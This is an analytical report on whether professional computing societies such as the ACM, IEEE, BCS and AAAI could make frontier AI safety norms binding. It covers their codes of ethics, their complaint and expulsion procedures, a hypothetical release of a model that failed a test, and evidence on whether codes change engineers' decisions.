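# Professional computing societies as a possible channel for frontier AI safety norms

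## What professional computing societies are and what a binding norm needs

Professional computing societies are voluntary organizations whose members work, study or do research in computing. They publish journals, run conferences, give awards, advise governments and write codes of ethics, which set out what members owe the public, their employers and their colleagues. The two largest are the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which began in the United States and now have international memberships. Britain has BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, still often called the British Computer Society. AI researchers also have the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

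A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The societies train none of these models, but many of the people who build them are computer scientists and engineers, whom the societies exist to serve. A society could therefore try to set safety norms for its members at those companies, such as which tests a model must pass before release or when an engineer has to report a danger. Whether such a norm would bind them depends on what the societies control and on what any norm needs to constrain someone who would rather ignore it.

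### The four societies

The ACM was founded in 1947, and its members include academics, practitioners and students. Crick (2026), its incoming treasurer, reports in *New role* that it has 103,009 members, more than half of them outside the United States. It has 1,068 local chapters and 37 special interest groups, each devoted to a field such as graphics or AI, and a council of 16 governs it. The ACM's influence comes mostly from publishing and meetings. It runs the ACM Digital Library, which holds its journals and conference papers, and sponsors 250 conferences and workshops a year. It also gives the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing.

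Its income comes from the same activities. ProPublica's *Association For Computing Machinery Inc*, which reproduces figures from the society's tax filings, shows revenue of $88.3 million in the year to June 2024. About 85 per cent came from programme services, the tax category for what a charity earns by doing its work, and under 10 per cent from contributions. Crick describes the following year's revenue as "comfortably in nine figures", which would mean more than $100 million. Dues add nothing to the surplus. In a reply to a critic in its magazine, Communications of the ACM, the society attributed the surplus to conferences, investment returns and advertising.

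The IEEE is about five times as large and covers electrical engineering as well as computing. It was formed in 1963, when the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, founded in 1884, merged with the Institute of Radio Engineers, founded in 1912. It has over 533,000 members in more than 190 countries, and over 69 per cent of members are outside the United States. Membership passed 500,000 for the first time in 2025 (IEEE, 2025). ProPublica's *Institute Of Electrical And Electronics Engineers Inc* shows revenue of $650 million in 2023, 88 per cent of it from programme services, and net assets of just over $1 billion.

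Three parts of the IEEE matter for AI. The IEEE Computer Society publishes computing journals and magazines; its *2025 in Review* mentions *IEEE Software* and several of the research journals. IEEE-USA represents American members on public policy and careers. The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) develops technical standards, which are documents that state requirements or methods and are drafted and voted on under a formal procedure. Its best-known standards are 802.11 for Wi-Fi and 802.3 for Ethernet. Technology Magazine's *TOP 10* (2026), a trade-press ranking, locates the IEEE's "true power" in its standards. That seems right, because a company that wants its laptops to connect to other people's networks has a commercial reason to follow 802.11 even if none of its engineers has ever joined the IEEE.

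BCS, unlike the American societies, awards a chartered title. It began in 1957 and later received a Royal Charter, the British Crown's formal grant of incorporation. BCS's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to August 2025 reports 69,691 members, including 13,447 students and 3,870 Fellows. Members who meet BCS's standard can become Chartered IT Professionals. This certification is voluntary, and people without it may lawfully do the same work. BCS argues that anyone with a significant role in information technology should demonstrate competence and ethics through professional registration. Its income fell from £25.2 million to £21.9 million in the same financial year, mainly because its apprentice assessment business shrank, and it made about 40 staff redundant.

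Of the four societies, AAAI is the closest to frontier AI in subject and the smallest financially. It was founded in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. It runs conferences, publishes their proceedings and a quarterly magazine, and awards grants. Its public description of itself includes no membership count. ProPublica's *Association For The Advancement Of Artificial Intelligence* shows revenue of $5.1 million in 2024 and total wages of about $560,000. A society of that size could convene a panel to hear a complaint but could hardly investigate a large company.

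The societies mostly control recognition and an audience: a place in a journal or on a conference programme, a fellowship, a prize. Even there they have rivals, because the big machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR belong to separate non-profit bodies. The ACM is also giving up control over who can read its papers. ACM's *The Blue Diamond* (2025) reports that the ACM council reaffirmed its plan to move on 1 January 2026 to open-access publishing, which lets anyone read articles free. Over 1,800 institutions, which produce about 74 per cent of ACM's articles, had already joined the scheme. The change is good for science, but it also means that people who leave the society, or whom it expels, can still read its papers.

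### Societies, regulators, trade associations and unions

Three other kinds of body make rules for an industry or speak for people in it. They differ from a professional society in whom they can reach and what they can do to someone who disobeys.

| Body | Who falls under it | Main work | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional society | Individuals in one occupation who choose to join | Publishing, conferences, codes of ethics, certification | Expulsion of a member |
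| Regulator | Everyone the law names, willing or not | Enforcing legal duties | Fines, orders to stop, loss of a licence |
| Trade association | Companies that choose to join | Promoting their shared interests | Expulsion of a company |
| Trade union | Employees who join, and often others in the same workplace | Bargaining with employers over pay and conditions | A strike against the employer |

Professional societies and trade associations are funded differently. The Association for Competitive Technology, a trade association for technology companies, took in $15.5 million in 2024. According to ProPublica's *Association For Competitive Technology*, 96 per cent of that came from contributions, which donors cannot deduct from tax, and none came from programme services. The ACM, the IEEE and the AAAI are charities funded largely by their publications and events. This gives them some independence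 from any one company, but it also leaves them without direct power over companies, since a society's rules apply at OpenAI only to employees who are members.

BCS comes closest to being a regulator, because it takes part in a national system of registration. The Engineering Council's *Annual Report and Financial Accounts 2025* describes how the council sets standards of competence and commitment for British engineers, keeps the national register, and authorises professional institutions to assess candidates for it. BCS awards some of these registrations alongside its own titles. This system resembles that of a regulated profession, except that people in Britain can lawfully write software or train an AI model without being registered.

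### Five conditions

Suppose a society barred its members from approving a new model for release until tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, were complete. Suppose also that a manager at a frontier developer is under pressure to launch a model next week, with the tests half done. Five conditions determine whether the rule would bind that manager.

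A binding norm needs coverage, meaning that it applies to the person who makes the decision. If the manager who decides on a launch never joined the society, its rule is only advice to them. The rule also needs content, meaning that it is specific enough for the manager to know how to follow it. "Complete these tests" has content once somebody has specified the tests. "Avoid harm" has much less, because a manager can sincerely believe that a launch next week will do no harm.

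Detection means that breaches come to light. This is hard here because release decisions happen inside companies whose staff owe them confidentiality, and a customer who uses the finished model cannot tell which tests were skipped. Jurisdiction means that some body has the authority to accept a complaint, ask the manager for an answer and reach a finding. Finally, there has to be a penalty that the manager would give up something to avoid.

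A norm needs all five together, and strength in one makes up poorly for weakness in another. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people who approve releases are members, one breach in ten comes to light, and the society takes up half of the cases it hears about. If these chances are independent, the probability that a breach leads to a ruling is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in forty. Even if every ruling goes against the member, a penalty that a manager would pay $100,000 to avoid has an expected cost of only $2,500, which is small compared with the benefit of launching on schedule. If any of the three chances is zero, the expected cost is also zero, however severe the penalty.

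People sometimes follow norms that meet few of the five conditions, out of conviction, habit or a desire for their colleagues' respect, and a code of ethics may influence them in this way. The conditions are meant for cases where a person or company has a strong reason to break the rule. These cases matter most for safety because frontier developers compete to release better models.

### How medicine meets them

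In the United States, a doctor needs a licence, which is the state's permission to practise medicine. A state medical board issues licences to applicants who have a medical degree, have passed national examinations and have trained under supervision. Because practising without a licence is a crime, the board's authority covers every practising doctor in the state, and none can opt out and keep practising.

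The content of the norms comes partly from statutes, which list grounds for discipline such as treating patients while drunk, and partly from the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. To detect violations, the boards rely on complaints from patients, nurses and other doctors. They also rely on reports required by law, from hospitals about certain disciplinary actions and from insurers about malpractice payments. These reports go into a national data bank, which a hospital must consult before it lets a new doctor treat patients. The board's jurisdiction is clear because the law empowers it to investigate, demand records and hold a hearing.

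If the board finds against a doctor, it can issue a reprimand, impose conditions, or suspend or revoke the licence. A doctor whose licence is revoked loses their livelihood and cannot easily start again in another state, because the board there can look up the record. The British equivalent of revocation is striking off, in which a tribunal removes the doctor from the General Medical Council's register. A struck-off doctor cannot lawfully practise for any employer, public or private. Detection is the weakest part of both countries' systems, because the authorities mostly wait for someone to come forward, and doctors can be reluctant to report one another.

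The American Medical Association, the ACM's medical counterpart, supplies very little of this force. It is a voluntary society that publishes a code of medical ethics and can expel members, but most American doctors do not belong to it, and a doctor it expels keeps their licence and can continue to see patients. The state provides the coverage, jurisdiction and penalties. The profession mainly contributes the content of the norms, because boards and courts turn to medical opinion to decide what a competent doctor would have done.

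Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020), in *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, want something similar for AI. They argue that doctors and lawyers were among the first professionals to be regulated because their work can affect people's health and rights. Technology companies can arguably do even more damage, yet their practitioners answer to no regulator. They also point out that an employee who objects to an unethical project has few options, but one who could lose an accreditation by going along with it has a reason to refuse that an employer must take seriously.

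The comparison has limits. A doctor treats a particular patient, and if the treatment goes wrong, the medical records usually show who gave it. But hundreds of people may contribute to a frontier model, and the decision to release it can rest with executives who are not engineers. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines propose making one accredited "AI architect" responsible for certifying a product, which assumes that a company would give that person the power to stop a release.

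### Where a computing society starts

By default, a computing society can write the content of a norm and has jurisdiction over its own members, which meets two of the five conditions. AAAI, for instance, addresses its code to all AI professionals, but its Executive Council can suspend or expel only members. Coverage is limited to people who join, detection depends on someone reporting a breach, and expulsion takes away neither a person's job nor their right to do it.

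There appears to be no public figure for how many staff at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind belong to a professional computing society. The ACM, the IEEE and BCS publish membership totals by country, chapter or grade, but not by employer. The closest comparison is BCS's share of the whole British IT workforce. BCS puts that workforce at well over a million people and has 56,244 non-student members, so even if all of them worked in IT in Britain, they would make up less than 6 per cent of it. Frontier staff may join at a higher rate, since many come from academic research, or at a lower one, since their employers do not require it. Those who join can resign at any time and keep their jobs, whereas a doctor who gives up a licence has to stop practising.

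## What the codes of ethics require, and whether they change decisions

Anyone who joins the ACM or renews a membership agrees to follow its code of ethics. The IEEE's code opens with a similar promise by IEEE members. Both codes are short and public, and in 1999 the two societies jointly approved a third for software engineering. Several clauses in these codes apply to frontier models, although the drafters did not have such models in mind. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic who belongs to one of the societies has in principle accepted those clauses.

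### From rules to ideals

The ACM published guidelines for professional conduct in 1966 and adopted its first formal code in 1972, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. *Making a Positive Impact*, a later article in Communications of the ACM by members of the ACM's ethics committee, explains that the 1992 code replaced rules mandating particular technologies, which might go out of date, with broad ethical principles. The ACM also shifted the code's main purpose from monitoring members to teaching them. It is much harder to show that someone has broken a broad principle than a specific rule.

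The IEEE has had a code since 1974. In 1990 its board approved a text of ten brief commitments. In the first, members accepted responsibility for making engineering decisions consistent with the public's safety, health and welfare, and promised to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public or the environment. The text as revised through June 2020 keeps the disclosure promise and strengthens the rest of the commitment. Members now "hold paramount" the safety, health and welfare of the public. The text also commits them to protect privacy, avoid harassment and not retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. AI appears once, in a commitment to improve public understanding of emerging technologies, "including intelligent systems". To change the text, the IEEE must publish a proposal at least three months ahead and win two-thirds of the votes of the directors present.

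The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, the 1999 joint code of ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, is more detailed, with about 80 numbered clauses. Its preamble explains that without details, "the aspirations can become high sounding but empty". *Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity* (Wright, 2007) quotes clause 6.07, which requires engineers to avoid claims about their software that are false, speculative, vacuous, misleading or doubtful. ACM still lists the joint code among its policies, alongside its own code.

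### The 2018 revision

A task force under the ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE) wrote the society's current code. COPE maintains the code and handles complaints about members. The task force published three drafts for comment between 2016 and 2018, and the ACM Council adopted the final text on 22 June 2018. By then, many of the questions members sent to COPE were about AI, machine learning and robotics.

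The second draft replaced the 1992 code's "moral imperatives" with "ethical principles". The drafters explained in Communications of the ACM that they wanted to guide a wide range of people, including students, managers and non-members, and did not want anyone to follow the text as rigid rules. In a later Communications article, *ACM Code of Ethics*, they counted three uses of "must" in the third draft and 76 of "should". They preferred "should" because principles can conflict. If an engineer must keep a secret and must also warn the public, she breaks the code whatever she does, even if she chooses rightly. With "should", she can explain why she put one principle ahead of the other.

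That is a good argument about ethics, but it makes for a weak norm, because a manager under pressure to launch can also explain why one principle gave way to another. The drafters did include a clause that makes the public good the central concern in all professional work and takes priority when principles conflict. But they declined requests to define "public good" or "harm", arguing that social values change and that a competent professional should be able to reflect on what such words mean.

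The drafters had the most trouble with harm. The first draft prohibited any use of computing that harms users, the public or anyone else with a stake. Some members objected that military and police software does harm on purpose, and others that nearly every system does a little. The final Principle 1.2 defines harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". People who build harm into a system on purpose must make sure that it is ethically justified, and people who cause it by accident must undo or reduce it as far as they can. This leaves considerable room for judgment. In a worked example published with the code, a security team releases a destructive worm against a company that hosts criminal software. The ACM (2018) approves the release, provided that milder methods have failed and the team limits the damage to bystanders.

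The task force refused members' requests for principles specific to AI because it thought that duties for a given technology followed from the general ones and that COPE could update supporting materials far more easily than the code. The adopted text nevertheless names machine learning. Principle 2.5 had required thorough evaluation of systems and their risks since 1992, and in 2018 it gained three sentences of guidance. Professionals should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce risks in machine learning systems. A system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict needs frequent reassessment as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". Professionals must also report to "appropriate parties" any issue that might result in major risk. This is one of the few places where the final text uses "must".

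Two smaller edits to the ACM's *Code of Ethics* matter as much for frontier AI. The 1992 code's honesty principle required disclosure of a system's limitations and problems. The 2018 code adds the system's capabilities, which are what dangerous-capability tests measure. The first two drafts of the 2018 code limited the duty to report system risks to risks of "serious" personal or social harm. The third draft removed "serious", so the duty now covers any sign of possible harm.

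### Since 2018

The Code has spread among computing societies more than it has changed. Wolf reports in the *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* (COPE), covering July 2023 to June 2024, that the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), an umbrella body for national computing societies, had adopted the Code as its own, and that COPE was discussing adoption with BCS. COPE was also helping UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, to use the Code in a framework for AI accountability. Two further projects, each with a budget of $5,000, explored how the Code might apply to non-members and what part it could play in AI ethics. COPE's four funded projects together spent less than $23,000, a tiny fraction of the ACM's revenue. Only four of the committee's 21 members came from industry.

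A more ambitious effort seems to have stalled. In February 2023 Yannis Ioannidis, then the ACM's president, announced ten Presidential Task Forces in *Communications of the ACM*. The one on the Code of Ethics was to publicise the Code and investigate how a document that applies to individuals "may become relevant to companies". That is the right question for frontier AI, since companies decide whether to release models. Ioannidis wanted reports by the early autumn. When he later stood for a second term, he wrote in *ACM Statement* that the aim was to "actionalize the Code principles" and that the ten groups were "at various stages of development". In mid-2024 Wolf wrote that COPE's members stood "ready to lead and assist" the ethics task force, which suggests that its main work still lay ahead. In May 2026 Crick mentioned the ten groups as part of the outgoing president's strategic plan but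 did not report what the ethics task force had concluded. It appears to have published nothing, and the ACM appears not to have revised the Code since 2018.

Other professions have moved faster. In April 2026 the Institution of Civil Engineers, a British professional body, announced an overhaul of its code of conduct. According to ICE (2026), the new code includes specific guidance on maintaining integrity and accountability when using AI tools. It also gives clearer directions for raising concerns about a member and, for the first time, requires members to give the environment the same regard as health and safety. The same month, the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which represents pollsters, presented its members with changes to its code that AAPOR (2026) attributes partly to the growing use of AI. AAPOR had been reviewing its code every five years, while the ACM went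 26 years between its last two versions.

These revisions are a weaker model for computing than they seem. A civil engineer who relies on a chatbot's calculation is using AI, and the engineer's duty to check the work covers most of the problem. The people who train frontier models have to decide whether to release a product that might help a stranger kill thousands of people, and neither body has had to write a rule for that decision.

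### A model that fails its test

Suppose a frontier developer's written safety policy bars the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, unless safeguards reliably block such help. A new model gives such help, and its safeguards stop most of the dangerous requests but not all. A rival launched a comparable model last week. The manager orders a release on Monday and asks an engineer, who belongs to both the ACM and the IEEE, to move the model onto the public servers.

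| Her question | ACM Code (2018) | IEEE Code (June 2020) | Software engineering code (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May she write that the model is safe? | No misleading claims (1.3) | Honest and realistic claims only (I.5) | No false, misleading or doubtful claims (6.07) |
| Must she report the failed test? | Yes, to "appropriate parties" (2.5) | Yes, promptly, to an unnamed recipient (I.1) | Yes, to appropriate persons or authorities (1.04) |
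| Must she keep it confidential? | Yes, unless it is evidence of a breach (1.7) | No clause | Only where that suits the public interest and the law (2.05) |
| May she refuse the work? | Yes, on her own ethical judgment (2.6) | No clause | Managers may not ask for work that breaks the code (5.11) |
| Should the release go ahead? | Only with frequent reassessment of risk (2.5) | Public safety is paramount (I.1) | Engineers may approve only software they have good reason to think safe (1.03) |

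The codes are firmest on honesty. All three forbid her to write that the model passed, even if her manager wants her to. Her position is less certain if the manager wants the failed test left out of the public documentation, because the ACM code requires full disclosure only to "the appropriate parties", and a company can argue that the public is not one of them.

She must also report the result, but the manager already has it. Under Principle 1.2 of the ACM's Code, if leaders do not act to reduce a risk, it "may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'", after a careful assessment, since misguided reporting can itself do harm. However, Principle 1.7 protects trade secrets and unpublished research unless they are evidence that someone has broken the law, the organization's own rules or the Code. Even then, she may disclose them only to "appropriate authorities". The company's safety policy is such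 a rule, so the test result is evidence of a breach and she may take it to an authority. If the company rewrites its policy on Friday to permit the release, nobody has broken a company rule, and she can disclose the result only if the release breaches the Code itself, which is the point in dispute. As an IEEE member, she has a duty to disclose the danger without these limits, because the IEEE's code contains no duty of confidentiality.

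The same amendment also weakens the engineer's position under Principle 2.3, which requires professionals to follow their organization's rules, including its policies, unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. Before the amendment, this principle supports the engineer against the manager's order, but afterwards it supports the manager, and the engineer needs a compelling ethical reason to refuse.

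Whether the release itself is wrong depends mostly on Principle 2.5, which permits deployment if the risks are frequently reassessed. The manager can reasonably reply that the company will watch how people use the model, test it again every week and tighten the safeguards when they fail. This reply works only while the company keeps the model on its own servers, where it can change or withdraw it. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy, it can't recall the copies after a later reassessment, and the principle comes close to prohibiting release. Principle 2.9, on security, is less strict, stating that "the best option may be to not implement the system" where misuse is predictable.

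The software engineering code is stricter. Under clause 1.03, an engineer should approve software only with a well-founded belief that it is safe and passes appropriate tests, and nobody could hold that belief about this model on Monday. If the company had asked her to sign the release form, she would have had to decline. But it has asked her to move files, and a manager who reads the clause narrowly could say that this is not approval.

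An engineer who objects to working on a launch has her strongest protection in Principle 2.6 of the ACM Code, which makes a professional's ethical judgment "the final guide" in deciding whether to take on an assignment. She may therefore refuse, but the Code does not oblige the company to accept her refusal or stop the launch, and a colleague could do the work in an afternoon. The codes also apply to her manager if the manager is a member. Under the ACM Code, leaders should support policies that reflect its principles, and under the IEEE code, members may not retaliate against someone who reports a violation.

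So she can step aside lawfully and honourably under codes she has accepted, and the model is still released on Monday. Another engineer with the same documents could cite Principle 2.5 as a reason to help. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) raises this as a general objection to codes of ethics in software, arguing that their values are too open to settle a particular case, so developers can pick the ones that support what they already meant to do. It favours having development teams deliberate about ethics as part of their ordinary work.

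### Risk, rivals and automated research

None of the three codes addresses the hardest parts of the engineer's problem, including how much risk is acceptable. Under the ACM Code, professionals should ensure that "all harm is minimized", but no one reads this as forbidding every release, even though an unreleased model harms nobody. The engineer therefore has to weigh a small chance of mass death against benefits to millions of users, with no threshold, no method of estimating the chance and no indication of who should bear the burden of proof. Principle 3.7 comes closest to addressing this gap. When a system becomes part of society's infrastructure and no standard of care exists for it, computing professionals have a duty to see that someone develops one.

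In *The Future of Professional Ethics in Computing*, published in Communications of the ACM in July 2025 as Bernd Stahl took over the magazine's ethics column from Susan Winter, Stahl and Winter observe that discussion of ethics in AI is mostly about harm. They warn that this focus may reduce ethics to risk management and crowd out questions about what is good or how to reconcile conflicting interests. They may be right about much of computing, but an engineer whose model has failed a bioweapons test could use much more help with risk management than her code of ethics provides.

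The second gap concerns racing between companies. The manager's best argument is that the rival's model is already public and has weaker safeguards, so holding this one back leaves people with the more dangerous product. That is an appeal to the public good, which the Code puts first. Engineers at every company can make the same appeal, and if they all accept it, every model gets released. The codes govern what one professional does, and they have no clause about situations where each person's reasonable choice makes everyone less safe. When the new Code came out, Don Gotterbarn, who led the task force, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that it answers "a thousand times" the question of whether to facilitate things that are bad for society, and that the answer is no. But that helps only someone who already knows that the release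 is bad for society, and the manager denies that it is.

A company might shelve a model's launch and use the model internally to design its successor. The ACM's clause on unpredictable systems would still apply if internal use counts as deployment, which the text does not settle. If AI agents also write, run and summarise the safety tests, and the engineer reads a page a day, she still has the duties to evaluate thoroughly and to work only within her competence, but she may be unable to fulfil them at the speed of the work. The 2018 code mentions systems that "evolve in use" but has no provision for a system that does the professional's own job. A revision could add one fairly easily, for example by stating what a person must personally check before relying on an AI's evaluation of another AI.

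### The McNamara experiment

Better wording would matter little if engineers ignored it. The best-known evidence comes from *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). The researchers recruited 63 students from a university software engineering course and, through a survey company, 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional firm. About half read that the firm's culture was based on strong ethical standards, while the other half read that it was based on the ACM Code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

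Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas in random order and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Seven dilemmas came from questions programmers posted online, about matters such as collecting users' data or reporting a problem, and four came from an earlier study of corporate codes. One resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's engineers wrote software that cut a car's pollution only when it detected an official inspection.

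The Code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, for students or for professionals. On the Volkswagen dilemma, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the Code (43 per cent) were willing to write the software to deceive a safety inspector, compared with 21 of 56 (38 per cent) in the control group.

Writers on AI ethics have put a lot of weight on this experiment, which was too small to rule out a useful effect. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) summarises the finding as showing that the effectiveness of codes "is almost zero". But with groups of 49 and 56, a standard calculation gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the Code shifts answers by about 27 percentage points, and half that shift would be well worth having. On the dilemma about responsibility to report, 71 per cent of professionals with the Code chose the first of the two actions,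 against 59 per cent without it, a gap that may be due to chance.

The comparison group had also just read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the ACM's Code adds to a general appeal, which may have some effect by itself. McNamara and colleagues also preferred dilemmas that had divided their pilot participants, reasonably assuming that nobody needs a code for easy ones. But principles conflict in hard dilemmas, and the Code's drafters had deliberately left readers to resolve such conflicts. Participants reported in a questionnaire what they intended to do. In a real job, pressure from a boss, a deadline or share options would probably make their behaviour worse, with or without a code.

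The researchers cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no effect. There is less evidence from computing. A 1996 study found that codes did little to stop employees misusing computer systems, and that an employee's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. Later papers have mostly repeated the 2018 result. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) restates it and lists other work in which guidelines alone did not change decisions, and *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) still relies on it for the claim that the ACM and IEEE codes have no significant influence. A larger replication, with frontier developers' staff and a case like Monday's release, would be cheap and would settle more than citing the 2018 result again.

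However, none of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, a significant difference from the students who did not mention it. This suggests that a vivid case might influence decisions even when a list of principles does not. It does not prove that knowing the story changed anyone's mind, because people who follow the news may already be more scrupulous.

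### Training, and support for people who refuse

Defenders of codes can accept all this and say that nobody expected ten minutes of reading to change a decision. They can argue that a code works slowly, through teaching, and that it gives people a justification for refusals they already want to make.

The argument from teaching has some support. The ACM's booklet applies the Code to invented cases in four steps: consider who is affected, analyse which principles and rights apply, review the possible actions and evaluate the decision. COPE has been planning workshops for particular branches of computing and linking the Code to university curricula. *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), which shares its title with an IEEE document on AI, followed five student software projects that had to use a step-by-step method for ethical decisions. Having the method available made the students take more responsibility,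 even when they did not want to use it. Five student teams are weak evidence, but the finding is consistent with the Volkswagen result, since in both cases people behaved better when ethics was presented as part of a concrete problem. Stahl and Winter similarly claim in Communications of the ACM that codes can raise awareness, stimulate debate and develop good practice, though they put more weight on discussion among professionals than on the text.

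As for refusal, Cherri Pancake, who was the ACM's president when it adopted the Code, recalls a young programmer in *Programmers need ethics when designing the technologies that influence people's lives*, published in The Conversation. Having read the Code, the programmer now knew how to answer if a boss made a certain kind of request again. McNamara's experiment could not have detected this effect. An engineer who objects alone can appeal only to her own conscience. If she can cite a public standard that her profession wrote before the dispute began, her objection looks less like a matter of temperament, and the next person to refuse has a precedent. The ACM Code is well suited to this use because Principle 2.6 leaves the final decision about what she will work on to her.

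A code of ethics helps only if the boss recognises it. In McNamara and colleagues' sample, only 39 of the 105 professionals knew that the ACM had a code, and a manager who has never heard of a document is unlikely to defer to it. Financial incentives also work against the codes. In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist and former editor of Communications of the ACM, where the article appeared, argues that people at the big technology companies mostly avoid asking themselves hard questions. He quotes Upton Sinclair on how difficult it is to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it.

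Software engineers at Volkswagen objected to management about the emissions-cheating devices. They had recognized the wrong and spoken up, which is most of what a code of ethics can be expected to achieve. Management went ahead anyway, the engineers did not take their concerns to the authorities, and the cars went on sale.

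## Complaints, sanctions and expulsion

The ACM and the IEEE can both discipline members who break their codes of ethics, and the heaviest penalty at each is expulsion. They differ most in what conduct they will examine. The ACM expects members to follow its Code in all their professional work and can in principle judge any of it, while the IEEE accepts almost no complaints about what members do for their employers.

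### The ACM's procedure

Under the 2022 version of the ACM's enforcement procedure, any individual may complain to COPE, but only about a member of the society or of one of its special interest groups. COPE's chair may also open a case without a complaint. A complainant must identify the clauses at issue, describe the facts in as much detail as possible, and normally file within 180 days of the alleged breach.

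The chair screens each complaint and has sole discretion to drop it. Most complaints that fail at this stage contain too few facts to investigate, or the chair has good reason to think they were made in bad faith. Two other grounds matter more for AI companies. The chair and the ACM's chief executive may decline a complaint if another organisation has "a more substantial interest" in the dispute, or if the dispute is already the subject of a lawsuit or a government investigation. They may also postpone the complaint until the other organisation has dealt with the matter internally. The accused member receives a copy of the complaint whatever the chair decides.

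If the complaint is not dismissed, the ACM can offer remediation, in which the member agrees to do better and the matter stays confidential. Otherwise it begins a preliminary inquiry. Staff or COPE members interview both sides, read the documents they supply and, if necessary, consult expert members. They aim to finish within six months. The chair then consults the chief executive, decides whether the member broke the Code, and recommends a penalty. The mildest is a letter of admonishment. Others include counselling, community service, suspension, expulsion, and a ban on conferences, volunteering or publishing.

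A member who rejects the recommendation can have a hearing before the ACM Council. The Council first decides whether the breach more likely than not occurred and whether it justifies a penalty, then decides the penalty. Each decision requires three-quarters of all Council members, or 12 of 16, voting by secret ballot. The chair may instead offer a panel of three randomly chosen Council members, where two votes are enough, so the full Council is the safer choice for the accused.

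COPE finished updating the procedure in March 2024, according to Wolf. The president used to decide appeals alone, but the ACM now has an Appeals Committee, which can review both the finding and the penalty. The member has 30 days to appeal and must bring new material or information that might change the result. The committee tries to answer within 60 days, and its decision is final. The published rules also mention a "decision subcommittee" of COPE, which suggests that small groups now decide cases that the chair once decided in consultation with the chief executive.

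### The IEEE's procedure

The IEEE set up its Member Conduct Committee, now the Ethics and Member Conduct Committee, in 1978. According to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, the committee could originally discipline members who violated the code and support members whose jobs were at risk because they had upheld it. In 2021 the IEEE created a single channel for ethics reports and a separate Conduct Review Committee to handle them. It also extended the time limit for reporting from two years to five, according to its member publication, The Institute (2021).

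Anyone with personal knowledge of a violation can report it by phone or online, anonymously if they wish, through the IEEE's reporting line, which is run by an outside company, NAVEX. The IEEE asks for seven to ten business days to review a report, and closes it if the reporter doesn't answer a request for more information within ten business days. It tells the accused about the report and lets them respond. It does not tell the reporter the outcome or the reasons for it.

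The heaviest penalties need a hearing. Under the IEEE (2022) bylaws, the president appoints a hearing board with the directors' agreement. The board must find "cause", which can be a material violation of the code of ethics or the IEEE's other rules, or conduct seriously prejudicial to the IEEE. Two-thirds of the hearing board must agree, and then two-thirds of the directors present. The directors may reduce the sanction the board recommends but may not increase it. They can censure a member by letter, take away the grade of Senior Member or Fellow, suspend the member or expel them. An expelled member needs another two-thirds vote to return.

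The IEEE can also impose a lighter penalty without a hearing. In 2024 it removed the president of its Signal Processing Society and barred her from leadership positions, after concluding that she had made statements harmful to another member's reputation. She sued, and on 30 December 2025 a New York appeals court upheld the penalty, which runs through December 2027 (*In re Wu v. Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, Inc*, FindLaw). The court treated the bylaws as a contract between the IEEE and its members, and held that removal from office was not one of the sanctions for which the bylaws require a hearing.

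Under these bylaws an engineer who endangers the public at work could lose her membership, since a material violation of the code is cause for expulsion. The reporting line's rules make that very unlikely. IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report* requires the conduct to have a clear connection to the IEEE's own policies, operations or interests. The IEEE does not examine matters involving outside organisations, including members' employers, or review "potential, hypothetical, or future issues". Membership alone does not give it jurisdiction. It advises members worried about an employer to consult their own lawyer or the employer itself.

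The IEEE asks its members to hold public safety paramount, but its reporting line covers only conferences, committees, standards groups and journals, where public safety seldom depends on what one member does. Critics inside the IEEE trace part of this to a change of attitude in the late 1990s. *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics*, posted on the engineering history site ETHW, recounts that a former IEEE president on the committee opposed getting involved in ethics disputes between employees and employers. The committee began staying out of them around 1999, and this later became official policy. A draft set of reforms on the same site quotes a bylaw under which the committee may not "solicit or otherwise invite complaints", whereas COPE's chair can start a case alone.

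### What the cases have been about

The best figures for the ACM come from the *Disclosure Committee Report* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2023). The ACM's Council had asked the committee to consider how much the society should reveal about people it punishes.

| Type of complaint | Received per year | Fit to investigate | Investigated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication rules | About 100 | About 35 | Publications Board |
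| Harassment at ACM events | 10–15 | 5–10 | COPE |
| Code of Ethics | 5–10 | 2–5 | COPE |

The last row's figure of two to five Code investigations a year conflicts with the article's own table, which gives five to ten. Either way, the rate is tiny, since two to five a year is one investigation for every 20,000 to 50,000 ACM members. The article's example of a Code violation is a conflict of interest at a conference or journal that the ACM does not run.

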